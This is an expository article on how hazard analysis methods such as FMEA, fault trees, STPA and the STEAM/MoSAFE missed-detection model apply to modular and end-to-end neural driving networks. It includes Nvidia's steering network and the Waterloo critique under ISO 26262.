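# Hazard and event-sequence analysis of end-to-end driving networks

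## Why hazard analysis needs a system made of parts

In hazard analysis, engineers work out how a machine could harm people, and which events would lead to that harm, before any accident happens. In the car industry, they usually begin by dividing the vehicle into components. A component is a part with a specified function and interface that a team can develop and test separately, such as a camera, a lane-detection program or a steering motor. The engineers then trace a disturbance from one component to the next until it reaches the wheels. An end-to-end driving network is a neural network that developers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a steering command or a planned path. It leaves engineers few components to trace a disturbance through, because there may be only several million adjustable numbers between the camera and the steering.

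A car travels at 110 km/h on a divided highway with its automatic steering switched on. The road bends left, but the car turns too little and drifts over the right-hand line towards a steel barrier. How far an engineer can trace the cause depends on how the developers built the driving software.

### Three designs for the driving software

A conventional driving stack is a series of modules, each of which passes its result to the next. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, and many stacks add tracking after perception. Perception identifies objects and lane lines in the camera image. Tracking links each object from frame to frame to estimate its speed. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning chooses a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake. A person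 can read the result passed between any two modules, such as "right-hand line 1.8 metres from the car's centre". Kapse considers this the design's main advantage, because engineers can trace an error to a module. The design also has drawbacks. An object detector typically passes on only a box and a class label and discards the rest of the scene, and one misread traffic light can make the results of all later modules wrong.

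*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) defines a monolithic end-to-end network as a single model that replaces the whole chain and that developers train on the error between sensor input and final output. ALVINN, a road-following network from 1989, is small enough to describe completely. According to Kapse, it took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a laser range image of 8 by 32 points and one road-brightness signal. These fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 output units that encoded how sharply to turn. Nobody assigned any hidden unit to represent a lane line. Modern monolithic networks are vastly larger, but nobody assigns their hidden units such roles either.

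Modular end-to-end networks lie between the two. They keep named parts such as perception and planning, with explicit interfaces, but developers train the parts together, using errors in the final driving output to adjust the numbers inside every part. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chipmaker Nvidia, calls this the hybrid approach.

### From a hazard back to its causes

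In the first stage, hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers list the hazards, meaning potential sources of harm such as the car leaving its lane, and grade each one. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, did this for the US road-safety regulator on a generic system that steers continuously to hold a car in its lane. They listed 24 functions and applied seven guidewords to each, such as "less than intended" and "incorrect direction", which gave 153 malfunctions, 113 of which led to a vehicle-level hazard. The drift in the bend is their hazard H1, too little sideways correction. They graded it under ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic failures in road vehicles, by severity, exposure (how often a car is in that situation) and controllability (whether the people involved can still avert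 the harm). At highway speed, with an inattentive driver and a rigid obstacle beside the road, H1 falls in the worst class on all three counts and gets D, the strictest of the standard's four integrity levels. If the design keeps the driver attentive, the level drops to B. Many of the 24 functions are internal, such as detecting the left lane marking, but someone who knew only that the car steers itself could have identified and graded H1, so a monolithic network poses little difficulty at this stage.

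Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from a system's parts. For each part, the analyst tabulates the ways it can fail, the effects of each failure and the possible causes. Becker and colleagues covered four subsystems of the lane-centering system and nine neighbouring ones, and identified 53 failure modes and 211 potential faults. One entry under H1 is a failure of the control module's torque calculation, with causes that include a hardware fault, a broken or shorted connection, corrupted software parameters and an error in the algorithm itself. To build this table, the analyst needs a list of the parts and their functions. If a monolithic network replaces the lane detection and the torque calculation, the table has only one row for all of the driving software. That row correctly lists a wrong steering command caused by the network, but it doesn't identify what to fix.

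A fault tree goes in the opposite direction. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes it as a backward-stepping deduction from one unwanted "top event" to the combinations of lower events that produce it. The analyst joins the events with gates: an OR gate passes the failure upward if any input occurs, an AND gate only if all of them do. Every event is binary, so it either happens or it doesn't. For the drift, let T be "the car leaves its lane". Suppose T follows if the torque calculation is wrong (K), if the steering motor does not carry out the command (S), or if the camera software misplaces the lane line (L) while the map that could have corrected it is unavailable (M). Then

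T = K OR S OR (L AND M)

and, if the events are rare and independent, P(T) ≈ P(K) + P(S) + P(L)·P(M). The last term shows what the map contributes to safety. To write the formula the analyst has to know which internal events exist and how they combine. An end-to-end network would ordinarily be a single node in the tree, as Pitale and colleagues note, and the formula shrinks to T = N OR S, with N for "the network steers too little".

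Event sequence diagrams run forward in time. In the notation the US National Academies describe, a circle marks the initiating event, rectangles mark the events that can follow, in order, and diamonds mark the end states. The diagram branches at pivotal events, according to whether each one occurs. In NASA's scheme for probabilistic risk assessment, fault trees supply the causes of events along the way. For the drift, the initiating event could be low sun that washes out the right-hand line. The branches then depend on whether perception still reports the line, whether the planner holds the last good path if it doesn't, and whether the driver steers back in time if the car drifts anyway. The end states are a car in its lane, a car that crosses the line and recovers, and a car in the barrier. The driver's branch depends heavily on timing. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which distracted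 drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after an alert, and others in which drivers took nearer 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 21 metres in 0.7 seconds and about 300 metres in 10. The analyst needs the intermediate events, their order, and some way to tell whether each one happened. With a monolithic network, the analyst can't separate the perception and planner events, so the diagram goes from the sun to the steering command in one step.

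System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines control loops, whereas the other methods examine chains of failures. According to *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), an analyst can start with as little as one controller, one control action and one controlled process. The analyst then considers four ways in which the action can be unsafe: the controller does not give it, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or holds it too long. The bend is an example of the first, since the lane-centering module issues no correction although the car is to the right of its intended path. Becker and colleagues identified 48 unsafe control actions. A monolithic network fits this step well, since it is a controller and steering is its action, but it does not fit the next step, in which the analyst explains why the controller acted as it did.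 Leveson and Thomas look for the reasons in the feedback that reaches the controller, in its control algorithm, and in its process model, which is its internal record of the state of what it controls. For a conventional system, the analyst can write that the process model recorded the car as centered when it was 60 centimeters too far right. The design documents of a monolithic network cannot support such an explanation, because nobody designed a process model into the network. Kou and colleagues likewise object that ordinary STPA treats the whole end-to-end system as one black-box controller and cannot reach the interactions inside.

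### A car can leave the road with nothing broken

Engineers developed FMEA and fault trees to analyze things that break. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part or the whole system to fail, such as a cracked solder joint or a corrupted memory cell. ISO 26262 covers faults because it deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Becker and colleagues kept to that scope. They excluded perception failures and poor lighting when the electronics are working properly, and said that these need a separate analysis.

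The standard for that other analysis is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which are limits in what the designers specified or in how well the system performs. *Driving safety forward*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, describes the subject as "hazardous behavior in the absence of faults". *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) applies the standard's causal model to neural networks. In this model, a triggering condition, which is some circumstance of the scene, activates a functional insufficiency. The element then produces a deficient output, which may lead to hazardous behaviour, a deviation of the whole vehicle from the intended driving. For example, a perception network may encounter a kind of stop sign that was absent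 from its training data. If it fails to recognise the sign, the car may drive on. If it mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires stopping, the car stops and the deficient output does no harm.

Two cars may drift in the same bend for different reasons. In one, a chafed cable between the camera and the control module has cut out, which is a fault a mechanic can find. In the other, everything works, but the sun is low, a strip of fresh tar shines brighter than the painted line, and the network steers along the tar. If every part in that car were replaced with an identical new one and the same network were loaded, it would still follow the tar in the same light.

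The reason lies in what training achieves. A trained network is a formula f, and developers who train it to imitate human driving choose f to make an average error small:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here each xᵢ is a recorded image, yᵢ is the steering angle the human driver used, ℓ measures the mismatch, and n is the number of examples. Abrecht and colleagues point out that training typically gives each example equal weight, while safety depends on how severe the consequences are. If low sun on fresh tar in a bend makes up one image in 100,000, a very large error there barely changes the average. The car can then steer into the barrier even though the computer evaluates the formula correctly.

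In the ISO 21448 model, a deficient output comes from one element, and other elements may still catch it before it affects the vehicle's behaviour. For example, a planner can reject a lane line that jumps half a metre between frames. A monolithic network outputs the steering command or the path directly, so no later part of the driving software can catch an error unless the developers add a separate check.

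### What a causal trace requires

An accident can be traced to its cause even when nothing failed. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the landing legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded, so the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Nothing had failed, but the requirements did not cover the false signals. The loss can be explained in one sentence because the design contained a leg signal and a touchdown condition, and because someone could find the gap in the written requirements.

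A causal trace needs three things, whether or not anything has broken. The first is named intermediate states, such as the distance to the right-hand line. The second is specified behaviour at each interface, for instance that perception reports this distance to within 10 centimetres in daylight or reports that it found no line. Without such a specification, no one can call an intermediate value wrong. The third is a way to observe or alter each state. Suppose the drifting car's log puts the line 1.8 metres away when it was really 1.2 metres away. An engineer can change the value to 1.2, run the planner again and look at the path. If the new path stays in the lane, the lane estimate caused the drift. If the path still drifts, the cause, or another cause, lies further downstream.

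A monolithic network supplies none of these by design. Engineers can record and change every number inside it, but nobody assigned any of those numbers to represent the lane line, so engineers have no designated lane estimate to look up or correct. Only the overall mapping from image to steering has a required behaviour, and that requirement is often given as examples. A researcher might later find a pattern of internal activity that follows the lane position, but that finding would apply to one trained network and might no longer hold after retraining.

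Pitale and colleagues give three reasons why FMEA and fault trees suit such networks badly. Both methods work with discrete failure states, while a network's errors are statistical deviations in continuous internal representations. Both also assume traceable causes and effects, and behaviour that stays stable over time. The point about causes is central, but they overstate it when they write that clear causal chains do not exist in these systems. Every number in a network follows from earlier numbers by ordinary arithmetic, so there is a causal chain, but not one in terms that anybody specified. The point about stability is weaker, since a conventional tracker also gives different results for the same image depending on the frames before it.

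Having parts is not enough either. Leveson and Thomas argue that analysis by decomposition works only under certain assumptions, including that a component behaves the same alone as it does inside the whole system, and that feedback loops do not complicate the analysis. Modular end-to-end networks may violate the first assumption. Engineers can log their named states, but joint training adjusts the perception part to whatever helps its own planner, so the quality of a lane estimate on a test bench may not show how well the car will drive with it.

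## A traceable chain: from missed detections to a collision

In a conventional driving stack, the whole chain from missed detections to a collision can be traced. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) do this in *STEAM & MoSAFE* for a car approaching a stationary vehicle in its lane. The car's neural object detector misses the vehicle in some frames (single camera images or laser scans). If it misses the vehicle in enough frames, the car stops braking and may hit the vehicle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate how many missed frames a collision requires.

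STEAM, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model, adds time to the causal model of ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). A missed detection in a single frame rarely does harm, because the car can brake slightly harder a moment later. Errors become dangerous when they last too long for the car to compensate. Czarnecki and Kuwajima call a particular run of errors that causes hazardous behaviour a hazardous error sequence, for example misses in every frame from the 40th to the 70th. A hazardous error pattern describes a class of such sequences, such as "at least 19 misses in 150 frames". A hazardous behaviour pattern describes a class of hazardous vehicle behaviours, such as "brakes off for at least two seconds in total".

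A detector's average error rate is a poor guide to whether such patterns occur. Suppose a detector misses stationary vehicles in 5% of frames. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of 19 or more misses in an approach of 150 frames is about 1 in 5,000. Now suppose instead that the detector recognises 19 out of 20 vehicles in every frame but never recognises the twentieth, an oddly shaped trailer. The average is still 5%, but in one approach in 20 the detector misses the vehicle in every frame.

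Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, had already found this gap in earlier safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. In one template, the sample claim for the whole car was at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the sample claim for the detector was that it correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template had no argument leading from the detection rate to the crash rate.

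### How long the brakes can stay off

MoSAFE, the method that goes with STEAM, starts at the level of the whole vehicle. The car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the stationary vehicle is 117.5 metres ahead. The planner should stop the car 5 metres short of it. At every moment the planner computes the constant braking that would achieve this:

a = v² / (2(d − d_stand))

Here v is the car's speed, d is the distance to the stationary vehicle and d_stand is the 5-metre gap. At the start, a = 15² / (2 × 112.5) = 1 m/s², which is comfortable braking. If the car brakes at that rate, a stays at 1 m/s² and the car stops after 15 seconds. The planner does not brake while a is below 1 m/s². It brakes at a when a is between 1 and 8 m/s², and at 8 m/s², the car's maximum, when a is higher.

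Czarnecki and Kuwajima then switch the braking off for chosen periods. During an interruption, the car accelerates at 1 m/s² unless it is already doing 15 m/s. In one example, they interrupt the braking twice, for 1.9 and 2.1 seconds. After the first interruption, the car can still easily stop in time by braking at 2 m/s². After the second, even full braking can't stop it in time, and the car hits the vehicle at 6 m/s.

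Braking interruptions can vary in number, timing and length, so they can't all be tested one by one. The analysis relies on a theorem that for any set of interruptions, there is a single interruption, no longer than their total, that gives an impact at least as fast. It is therefore enough to find the worst moment for one interruption. The equations put this moment late in the approach, when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is 8.2 metres from the stationary vehicle. If the brakes then stay off for 1.97 seconds, the car speeds up to 4.5 m/s and covers 6.9 metres. Full braking from that speed takes the remaining 1.3 metres, so the bumpers just touch. No shorter interruption causes a collision, whenever it happens.

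Longer interruptions in detection can lead to faster impacts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use a statistical model of injuries to belted front-seat occupants to convert impact speed into the severity classes of ISO 26262, which run from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).

| Total time without braking | Highest possible impact speed | Worst severity class possible |
|---|---|---|
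| under 1.97 s | no collision | none |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

Each row gives a worst case. The two interruptions in the example total 4 seconds, which could in principle produce an S3 collision, but because of when they occurred, the impact speed was only 6 m/s, in the S1 range. The injury estimate is also cautious because it treats the impact speed as the change in the car's speed, although a car that hits a vehicle of equal mass loses only about half that speed. But the last threshold looks slightly too generous. By the paper's equations, a car that stops braking at 6.9 m/s reaches the stationary vehicle at 10.3 m/s after about 3.37 seconds, not 3.57.

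This half of the method needs only the circumstances that determine whether a failure to brake causes harm, such as a vehicle in the lane or a slippery road. The vehicle's colour is irrelevant here, although it may greatly affect detection.

### Working backward from the brakes

The second half of MoSAFE analyzes the car's software, which includes an object detector, a tracker and a planner that applies the braking formula. Czarnecki and Kuwajima work backward from the brakes, one component at a time, to find which inputs would have produced the dangerous output. The complete set of these inputs is called the weakest precondition of that output, "weakest" because it places no unnecessary restrictions on the input. Computer scientists usually derive weakest preconditions to find the inputs for which a program behaves correctly, but MoSAFE uses them to find the inputs that lead to the hazard.

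When the tracker reports no vehicle, the planner receives the maximum detection range as its distance, which is more than 117.5 metres. The formula then gives less than 1 m/s², so the planner does not brake. The time steps without braking therefore match exactly the time steps without a tracked vehicle.

The tracker is harder to analyze because it keeps a vehicle through short gaps in detection and drops it only after a set number of consecutive misses. Whether a given miss affects the planner therefore depends on the frames before it, which makes the exact set of dangerous sequences awkward to describe. The analysis instead uses a simpler set that is certain to contain all of them. The tracker can hide some of the detector's misses but never adds any, so if the planner went without a tracked vehicle for 19 steps, the detector must have missed the vehicle in at least 19 frames.

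At ten frames a second, the 15-second approach has 150 frames, and 1.97 seconds rounds down to 19 of them. The whole argument then fits on one line:

collision ⇒ brakes off in at least 19 steps ⇔ no tracked vehicle in at least 19 steps ⇒ at least 19 missed frames

Reading the chain from right to left gives a rule for detection. If the detector misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of the 150 frames, those misses cannot cause a collision. Nineteen misses would not necessarily cause one, because the tracker would bridge them all if they were spread evenly over the approach. Simplifying the tracker therefore makes the rule stricter than necessary but cannot make it unsafe.

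The rule depends on the model's assumptions that the tracker reports the exact distance whenever it reports a vehicle, that the speed reading is exact, and that the software reacts instantly. A real stack has delays, so the number 19 should not be used for another car, although the procedure for deriving it can be.

The authors also show what happens when a second input is wrong. If the planner receives too low a speed, it brakes too gently. Required braking grows with the square of speed, so a speed reading about 7% too low cuts the braking by 14%. This turns out to be nearly harmless. The car gets closer than it should, the formula then demands more braking, and the car stops less than 2.5 centimetres past its target. Even with the braking cut by half, it overshoots by less than 2 metres and stays within the 5-metre gap. For larger errors, the two causes join in a fault tree. If they are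 rare and independent,

P(hazardous braking) ≈ P(too many tracking misses) + P(speed reading far too low)

This resembles the lane-drift formula for a conventional car, except that each event is a pattern over time. An ordinary fault-tree event such as "detector fails" would be useless for a detector that fails briefly on almost every drive. Czarnecki and Kuwajima replace it with an event that has a duration and can be counted in a log. An event sequence diagram could show the same events in the order they occur, from the first missed frame to the impact.

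### A check on a real driving stack

The reliability of such a derivation depends on how well it models the car. This one was tested in a detailed simulator with WISE-ADS, a working driving stack from Waterloo. The stack has a neural detector for laser scans, a conventional tracker, a rule-based behaviour planner and separate speed and steering controllers. The simulated car reproduces a 2015 Lincoln MKZ, and earlier runs on a test track had confirmed that the real car brakes in much the same way.

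The researchers first fitted the model to this stack, including its reaction time. The fitted model predicted that 7 missed frames would be safe. If the tracker has already registered the stationary vehicle, it bridges another 9, for a total of 16. The researchers then intercepted the messages between detector and tracker and deleted the vehicle from 23 to 27 frames in a row, when the model predicted this would do the most damage. They ran each case 100 times. With 23 deleted frames there were no collisions. With 24 the car crashed in 17% of runs, and with 27 in all of them.

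The prediction was seven frames too conservative. Czarnecki and Kuwajima attribute most of the difference to the model's assumption that the car accelerates as hard as it can whenever it isn't braking, while the real stack accelerated more gently. The jump from no collisions to certain collisions within four frames supports STEAM's central idea that the length of an error sequence determines whether it causes harm.

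The evidence is thinner for the claim that 23 missed frames are safe, because a hundred runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The paper's sample safety case nevertheless relies on this simulated boundary. The proposed limit is on the probability of 24 or more misses within the 56 frames that the stack needs for a normal stop. This limit gives up the seven-frame margin and depends on the simulator as well as on the derivation.

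Still, the model saved a great deal of testing. Hits and misses can be arranged over 56 frames in 2⁵⁶ ways, about 72 quadrillion. Because the model had identified one unbroken run of misses as the worst arrangement, 500 simulations were enough, and they took seven and a half hours on a desktop computer. The paper applied the same approach to other situations, such as a slower vehicle merging in front and a failure to yield at a stop sign, but compared only the braking interruptions with the real stack.

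### The trace stops at the detector

The backward reasoning stops at the neural network. Engineers can specify what the planner and the tracker do and check the code against that specification. To continue through the detector, they would have to describe every image, or series of images, that makes it miss a vehicle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider this typically infeasible, because the detector computes a very complex function of a large number of pixels and nobody can inspect its logic as they would a conventional program's.

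So they switch from logic to statistics. They divide the expected driving conditions into groups, by weather, type of vehicle, road layout and so on. For each group, they propose to estimate from test recordings how often the detector produces the dangerous pattern. The contribution of one group to the collision rate is then at most

P(at least 19 misses | condition) × (how often the car meets that condition)

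Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle from behind in heavy rain once every 1,000 kilometres, and the detector produces the pattern in one of every 10,000 such approaches. Counting every occurrence of the pattern as a crash gives an upper limit of one collision in heavy rain per 10 million kilometres.

This departs from ISO 21448, which asks engineers to identify the triggering conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that this may be neither feasible nor necessary. A detector may miss a vehicle because of something next to it, or because of image noise that nobody could describe. To prove the cause, an engineer would need a second image that differs only in that respect, which may be impossible to make. They say that knowing how often the pattern occurs is enough to establish a limit on risk.

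They are right about the limit, as long as the test recordings resemble the roads on which the car will drive. A group called "heavy rain" may contain a rare combination, such as rain at dusk with a flatbed trailer, in which the detector fails every time. If the recordings don't include it, the estimated rate will be too low, and the calculation won't show the error. Engineers who don't know why the detector fails can still retrain it and measure again, make the planner more cautious, or keep the car off the road in conditions where the rate is too high. But they can't correct the specific fault, as they could with a faulty line in the tracker.

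Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, get somewhat closer to the causes. They train a second, readable model to predict when a detector will make mistakes. It groups past images by measurable conditions and attaches a rule to each group. For example, the rule for a group centred on clear weather, a city street, daytime and an image contrast of 0.67 predicts no error. Engineers can read the rules before the car is on the road, and can also use them as a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that checks the network while the car drives. But the rules only describe which conditions go together with errors, not how the detector arrives at an error, so the trace still ends at the detector's output.

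For a conventional stack, it is acceptable to stop the analysis here because the detector performs one task, its correct output is known for every labelled image, and the components after it have a precise tolerance for its errors.

### What carries over to an end-to-end network

The braking example has everything a causal trace requires. The distance to the stationary vehicle is a named state at two interfaces, the detector's output and the tracker's output. Each value can be checked against the true distance. The engineers could also delete the vehicle at one interface and observe the effect on everything downstream. In addition to identifying a cause, the example gives the amount of error that the rest of the system can tolerate.

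According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, the vehicle-level half of MoSAFE applies to any architecture, so it would still apply if a monolithic network replaced the detector, tracker and planner. This is because the 1.97 seconds follow from speeds, distances and brakes. An engineer can record the network's braking commands, add up the time during which it should have braked and didn't, and look up the worst possible severity in the same table. With enough simulated approaches, the engineer can also estimate how often the network exceeds each threshold.

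The component-level half of the analysis cannot be applied to an end-to-end network, which has no tracker output to check for missing vehicles. Engineers therefore cannot infer from 2.5 seconds without braking that the detector missed 25 frames. The network may have failed to register the vehicle, registered it but misjudged its distance, or learned to brake too late for vehicles of that kind. All three failures can produce the same braking behavior. The statistical step that Czarnecki and Kuwajima reserved for the detector must now cover the entire driving software. Testing is also more demanding. Engineers can test a detector on recorded drives, but once an end-to-end network brakes differently from the car that made the recording, the recorded images no longer show what its camera would see.

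Dividing a network into named parts does not automatically solve the problem. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also exclude systems that consist mainly of neural networks but aim at modularity, citing UniAD, a 2023 network with parts for perception, prediction and planning. Some or all of the interfaces in such designs carry latent representations, which are long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning for a human reader. A decoder can turn only some of this information into readable boxes around vehicles. If an engineer deletes a vehicle from the decoded boxes, the planning part may still receive information about it by another route, so the experiment that worked on WISE-ADS no longer isolates a cause. Czarnecki and Kuwajima make an exception for systems that developers train end to end but that keep conventional algorithms, in a form suitable for training, between the neural parts. Backward reasoning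 can still follow the defined logic of those algorithms.

The paper leaves developing a comparable method for end-to-end networks to future research. Later work from Waterloo has so far taken a statistical approach. In *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a master's thesis supervised by Czarnecki, Delcore (2026) exposed UniAD and a similar network, ST-P3, to 24 conditions such as bad weather, image distortion and failed cameras. Delcore then trained a predictor to estimate from the networks' readable side outputs how much the driving risk would rise. Predictors trained on severe conditions also worked in milder ones, but those trained on milder conditions did badly in severe ones. When the cameras cut out, UniAD detected nothing, while ST-P3 detected things that weren't there. A predictor like this can warn that the risk is rising, but it does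 not establish a number of missed detections below which a collision is impossible, the kind of result that made the braking example so useful.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most public papers on end-to-end driving offer empirical improvements, such as better benchmark scores or added emergency braking, and that formal verification of these networks is much less developed.

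Even for conventional stacks, the method so far covers only speeding up and slowing down. Czarnecki and Kuwajima leave steering errors to future research, so they give no threshold comparable to the 1.97 seconds for when a car drifts out of its lane in a bend. Such a threshold would depend on the curvature of the road and the distance to the lane's edge, and a steering error can use up that distance much faster than a braking error uses up 117 metres of clear road.

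## NVIDIA's steering network and the case against it under ISO 26262

By 2016, Nvidia had a neural network steering a car around New Jersey. Steering was the network's only task, and one that Czarnecki and Kuwajima left to future research. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that turns camera images into steering commands without a hand-written program to find lane lines or plan a path. A year later, Czarnecki and two colleagues at the University of Waterloo used this network as their example when arguing that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end driving.

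### Steering learned from 72 hours of driving

The network has nine layers and takes images from one camera behind the windscreen. The first layer rescales the pixel values by a fixed rule that training does not change. The next five are convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. Three fully connected layers then combine these responses into one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The engineers chose 1/r because r becomes infinite on a straight road, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero, from negative for left turns to positive for right turns. A left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres corresponds to a value of −0.002. The network has about 250,000 trainable parameters, processes 30 images a second and does not control the car's speed.

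By March 2016 the team had recorded about 72 hours of people driving, mostly in central New Jersey, by day and night, in rain, snow and fog, and sometimes into low sun. They kept only the stretches where the driver was staying in a lane, and overrepresented curves to remove a bias towards driving straight. Training adjusted the network's 250,000 parameters to minimise the average squared difference between its 1/r and the desired 1/r.

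Recordings of good driving seldom show how to get back from the edge of a lane, and a network trained on them alone would slowly drift off the road. The team therefore mounted extra cameras to the left and right of the central one, to take pictures resembling what the central camera would see if the car were off to one side. They created further positions and angles by warping the pictures, treating everything below the horizon as flat ground. For each altered picture, they calculated the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds and trained the network to produce it. The drifting car in the bend needs this kind of recovery. Because the correct steering came from the engineers' own rule, an analyst can check at least this part of the training data against that written rule.

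Before road tests, the team ran the network in a simulator that replays about 100 miles of recorded driving and shifts every image to match the simulated car's position. If the car strays more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counts an intervention and puts it back. The score assumes that a real driver would need six seconds for each:

autonomy = 1 − (6 × number of interventions) / (seconds driven)

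On the road, the car steered itself for about 98% of a typical drive from Nvidia's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. If each takeover lasted six seconds, the driver took over about 12 times an hour. The car also drove 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, without a takeover. This was a remarkable result for less than 100 hours of training data, but it is very weak evidence of safety. Ten miles without a takeover are compatible with a true rate of one every three or four miles.

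Hazard analysis depends on intermediate results such as lane detection. Bojarski and colleagues argued that engineers choose these results because people can interpret them, and that interpretability doesn't guarantee the best driving. They expected end-to-end training to eventually outperform a chain of modules.

### Which parts of the picture moved the wheel

The team soon wanted to know what the network, by then named PilotNet, was responding to. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) averaged the responses of all filters in each convolutional layer to get a map of where that layer was active. They enlarged the top map to the size of the one below, multiplied the two point by point, and repeated this down to the camera image, so that a region stayed bright only if it was active at every level.

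The bright regions mostly made sense. They included lane markings, the lower edges of cars and, on streets without markings, the parked cars along the side. They also included a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the team knew, had never appeared in the training data. The method did not highlight a crosswalk line that ran across the road.

A region can be bright and still have no effect on the steering, so the team ran an experiment on 200 images. They divided each image into bright regions and background, then moved one sideways and left the other in place. Moving the bright regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, almost as much as moving the whole image did, while moving the background changed it far less.

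This is causal evidence, because the team altered the input and measured the effect, but they altered nothing inside the network. In the case of the car that follows a strip of fresh tar in low sun, the method might well highlight the strip. If shifting the strip also turned the wheel, an engineer would have found the triggering condition but would still not know the steps between the tar and the steering.

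Two details of the experiment also make the result look clearer than it may be. The team widened the bright regions by 30 pixels, a distance they chose by trial and error, so some of the surroundings moved with them. They report the median change over the 200 images, which would hardly differ if the background controlled the steering in five of them. An accident is more likely to start in a situation like one of those five.

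### The Waterloo argument, premise by premise

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, looked for places where machine learning breaks the assumptions of the standard's first edition, from 2011. They accept learned software in principle, because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, so training on examples may be the only way to build a pedestrian detector, but they object to leaving the whole architecture to training.

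Salay and colleagues argue that Nvidia's network does not fit ISO 26262, which treats software as a hierarchy of components so that assessors can understand a complex system part by part and combine formal results about the parts. The network has layers, but these form a generic structure for executing whatever training puts into them, so training implements the driving function. An engineer may find groups of units in the trained network that seem to have distinct functions, but these groups emerged during training and "can change arbitrarily" after retraining on slightly different data. The network therefore lacks the level of separately developed units on which the standard relies. Salay and colleagues conclude that the standard should not encourage end-to-end use of ML. Their closing summary is stricter and recommends that the standard "only allow the use of ML at the component level".

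The premise about the standard is sound and still holds for the current edition. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that ISO 26262:2018 explicitly requires evidence at the level of software components, including unit verification and integration testing. A manufacturer could try to comply by declaring the entire network one component, but Salay and colleagues point out that this would violate the standard's rules that developers restrict the size of components and keep the contents of each closely related. They add that an oversized learned component inside a conventional stack raises the same problem.

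That last point is the paper's best, because it does not depend on end-to-end training, but it is hard to apply. Nvidia's nine layers take very little code, so a limit on code size would not rule them out, and a detector in a conventional stack may have far more parameters than Nvidia's network. The detector differs in having a single job that can be checked.

The claim that the layers are generic is mostly right. Bojarski and colleagues designed the convolutional layers to extract features and the fully connected ones to act as a controller, but acknowledged that end-to-end training prevents a clean division between the two roles. However, the last three layers receive only the convolutional layers' output, so they cannot recover the right-hand line if the convolutional layers have lost it. Analysis by network block, as in HySAFE-AI, relies on boundaries like this one, but no layer has a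 written function to check its output against.

The premise about instability is the weakest. Salay and colleagues reason that training settles into one of many local optima, which can differ greatly in structure even when they behave alike. That is plausible, but they cite no experiment for it. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared image classifiers of the same design trained from different random starting values. Some features appeared reliably in several networks and others did not. Groups of units often covered the same information but divided it differently among individual units. If the same is true of steering networks, "arbitrarily" is too strong, because an engineer could expect to find lane information again after retraining, though not in the same units.

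Even the weaker form of the premise complicates a safety case when the network is updated. A car on the road runs one fixed version of the network, so engineers can analyse that version despite the instability. When programmers change a tracker, they can list the altered lines and the functions that depend on them. But retraining can alter all 250,000 of the network's parameters at once, and engineers would have to locate and test every internal function again.

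Salay and colleagues also counted 75 software techniques in the standard, 34 of them for single units, and found that about 40% of those 34 do not apply to learned components, even if conventional code connects the components. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, separated the effects of lacking a specification from those of lacking interpretability, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods no longer apply. With a specification but a network that nobody can interpret, three quarters of the verification methods no longer apply, but almost all of the testing methods still do. A steering network is easier to specify than a pedestrian detector, since engineers can set a limit on how far the car may stray from the lane centre,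 as Nvidia's simulator did. They can test against that limit without looking inside the network, but they cannot use it to inspect the design.

Salay and colleagues are less critical of the standard's failure analysis than the conclusion of their 2017 paper suggests. They argue that faults in the training data, the learning algorithm or the layout of a network can only raise its error rate, so a learned component has a single failure mode, a wrong output for some input. They therefore see no need to change the failure analysis. Their approach is adequate for a detector, but for an end-to-end network it again produces the one-row FMEA.

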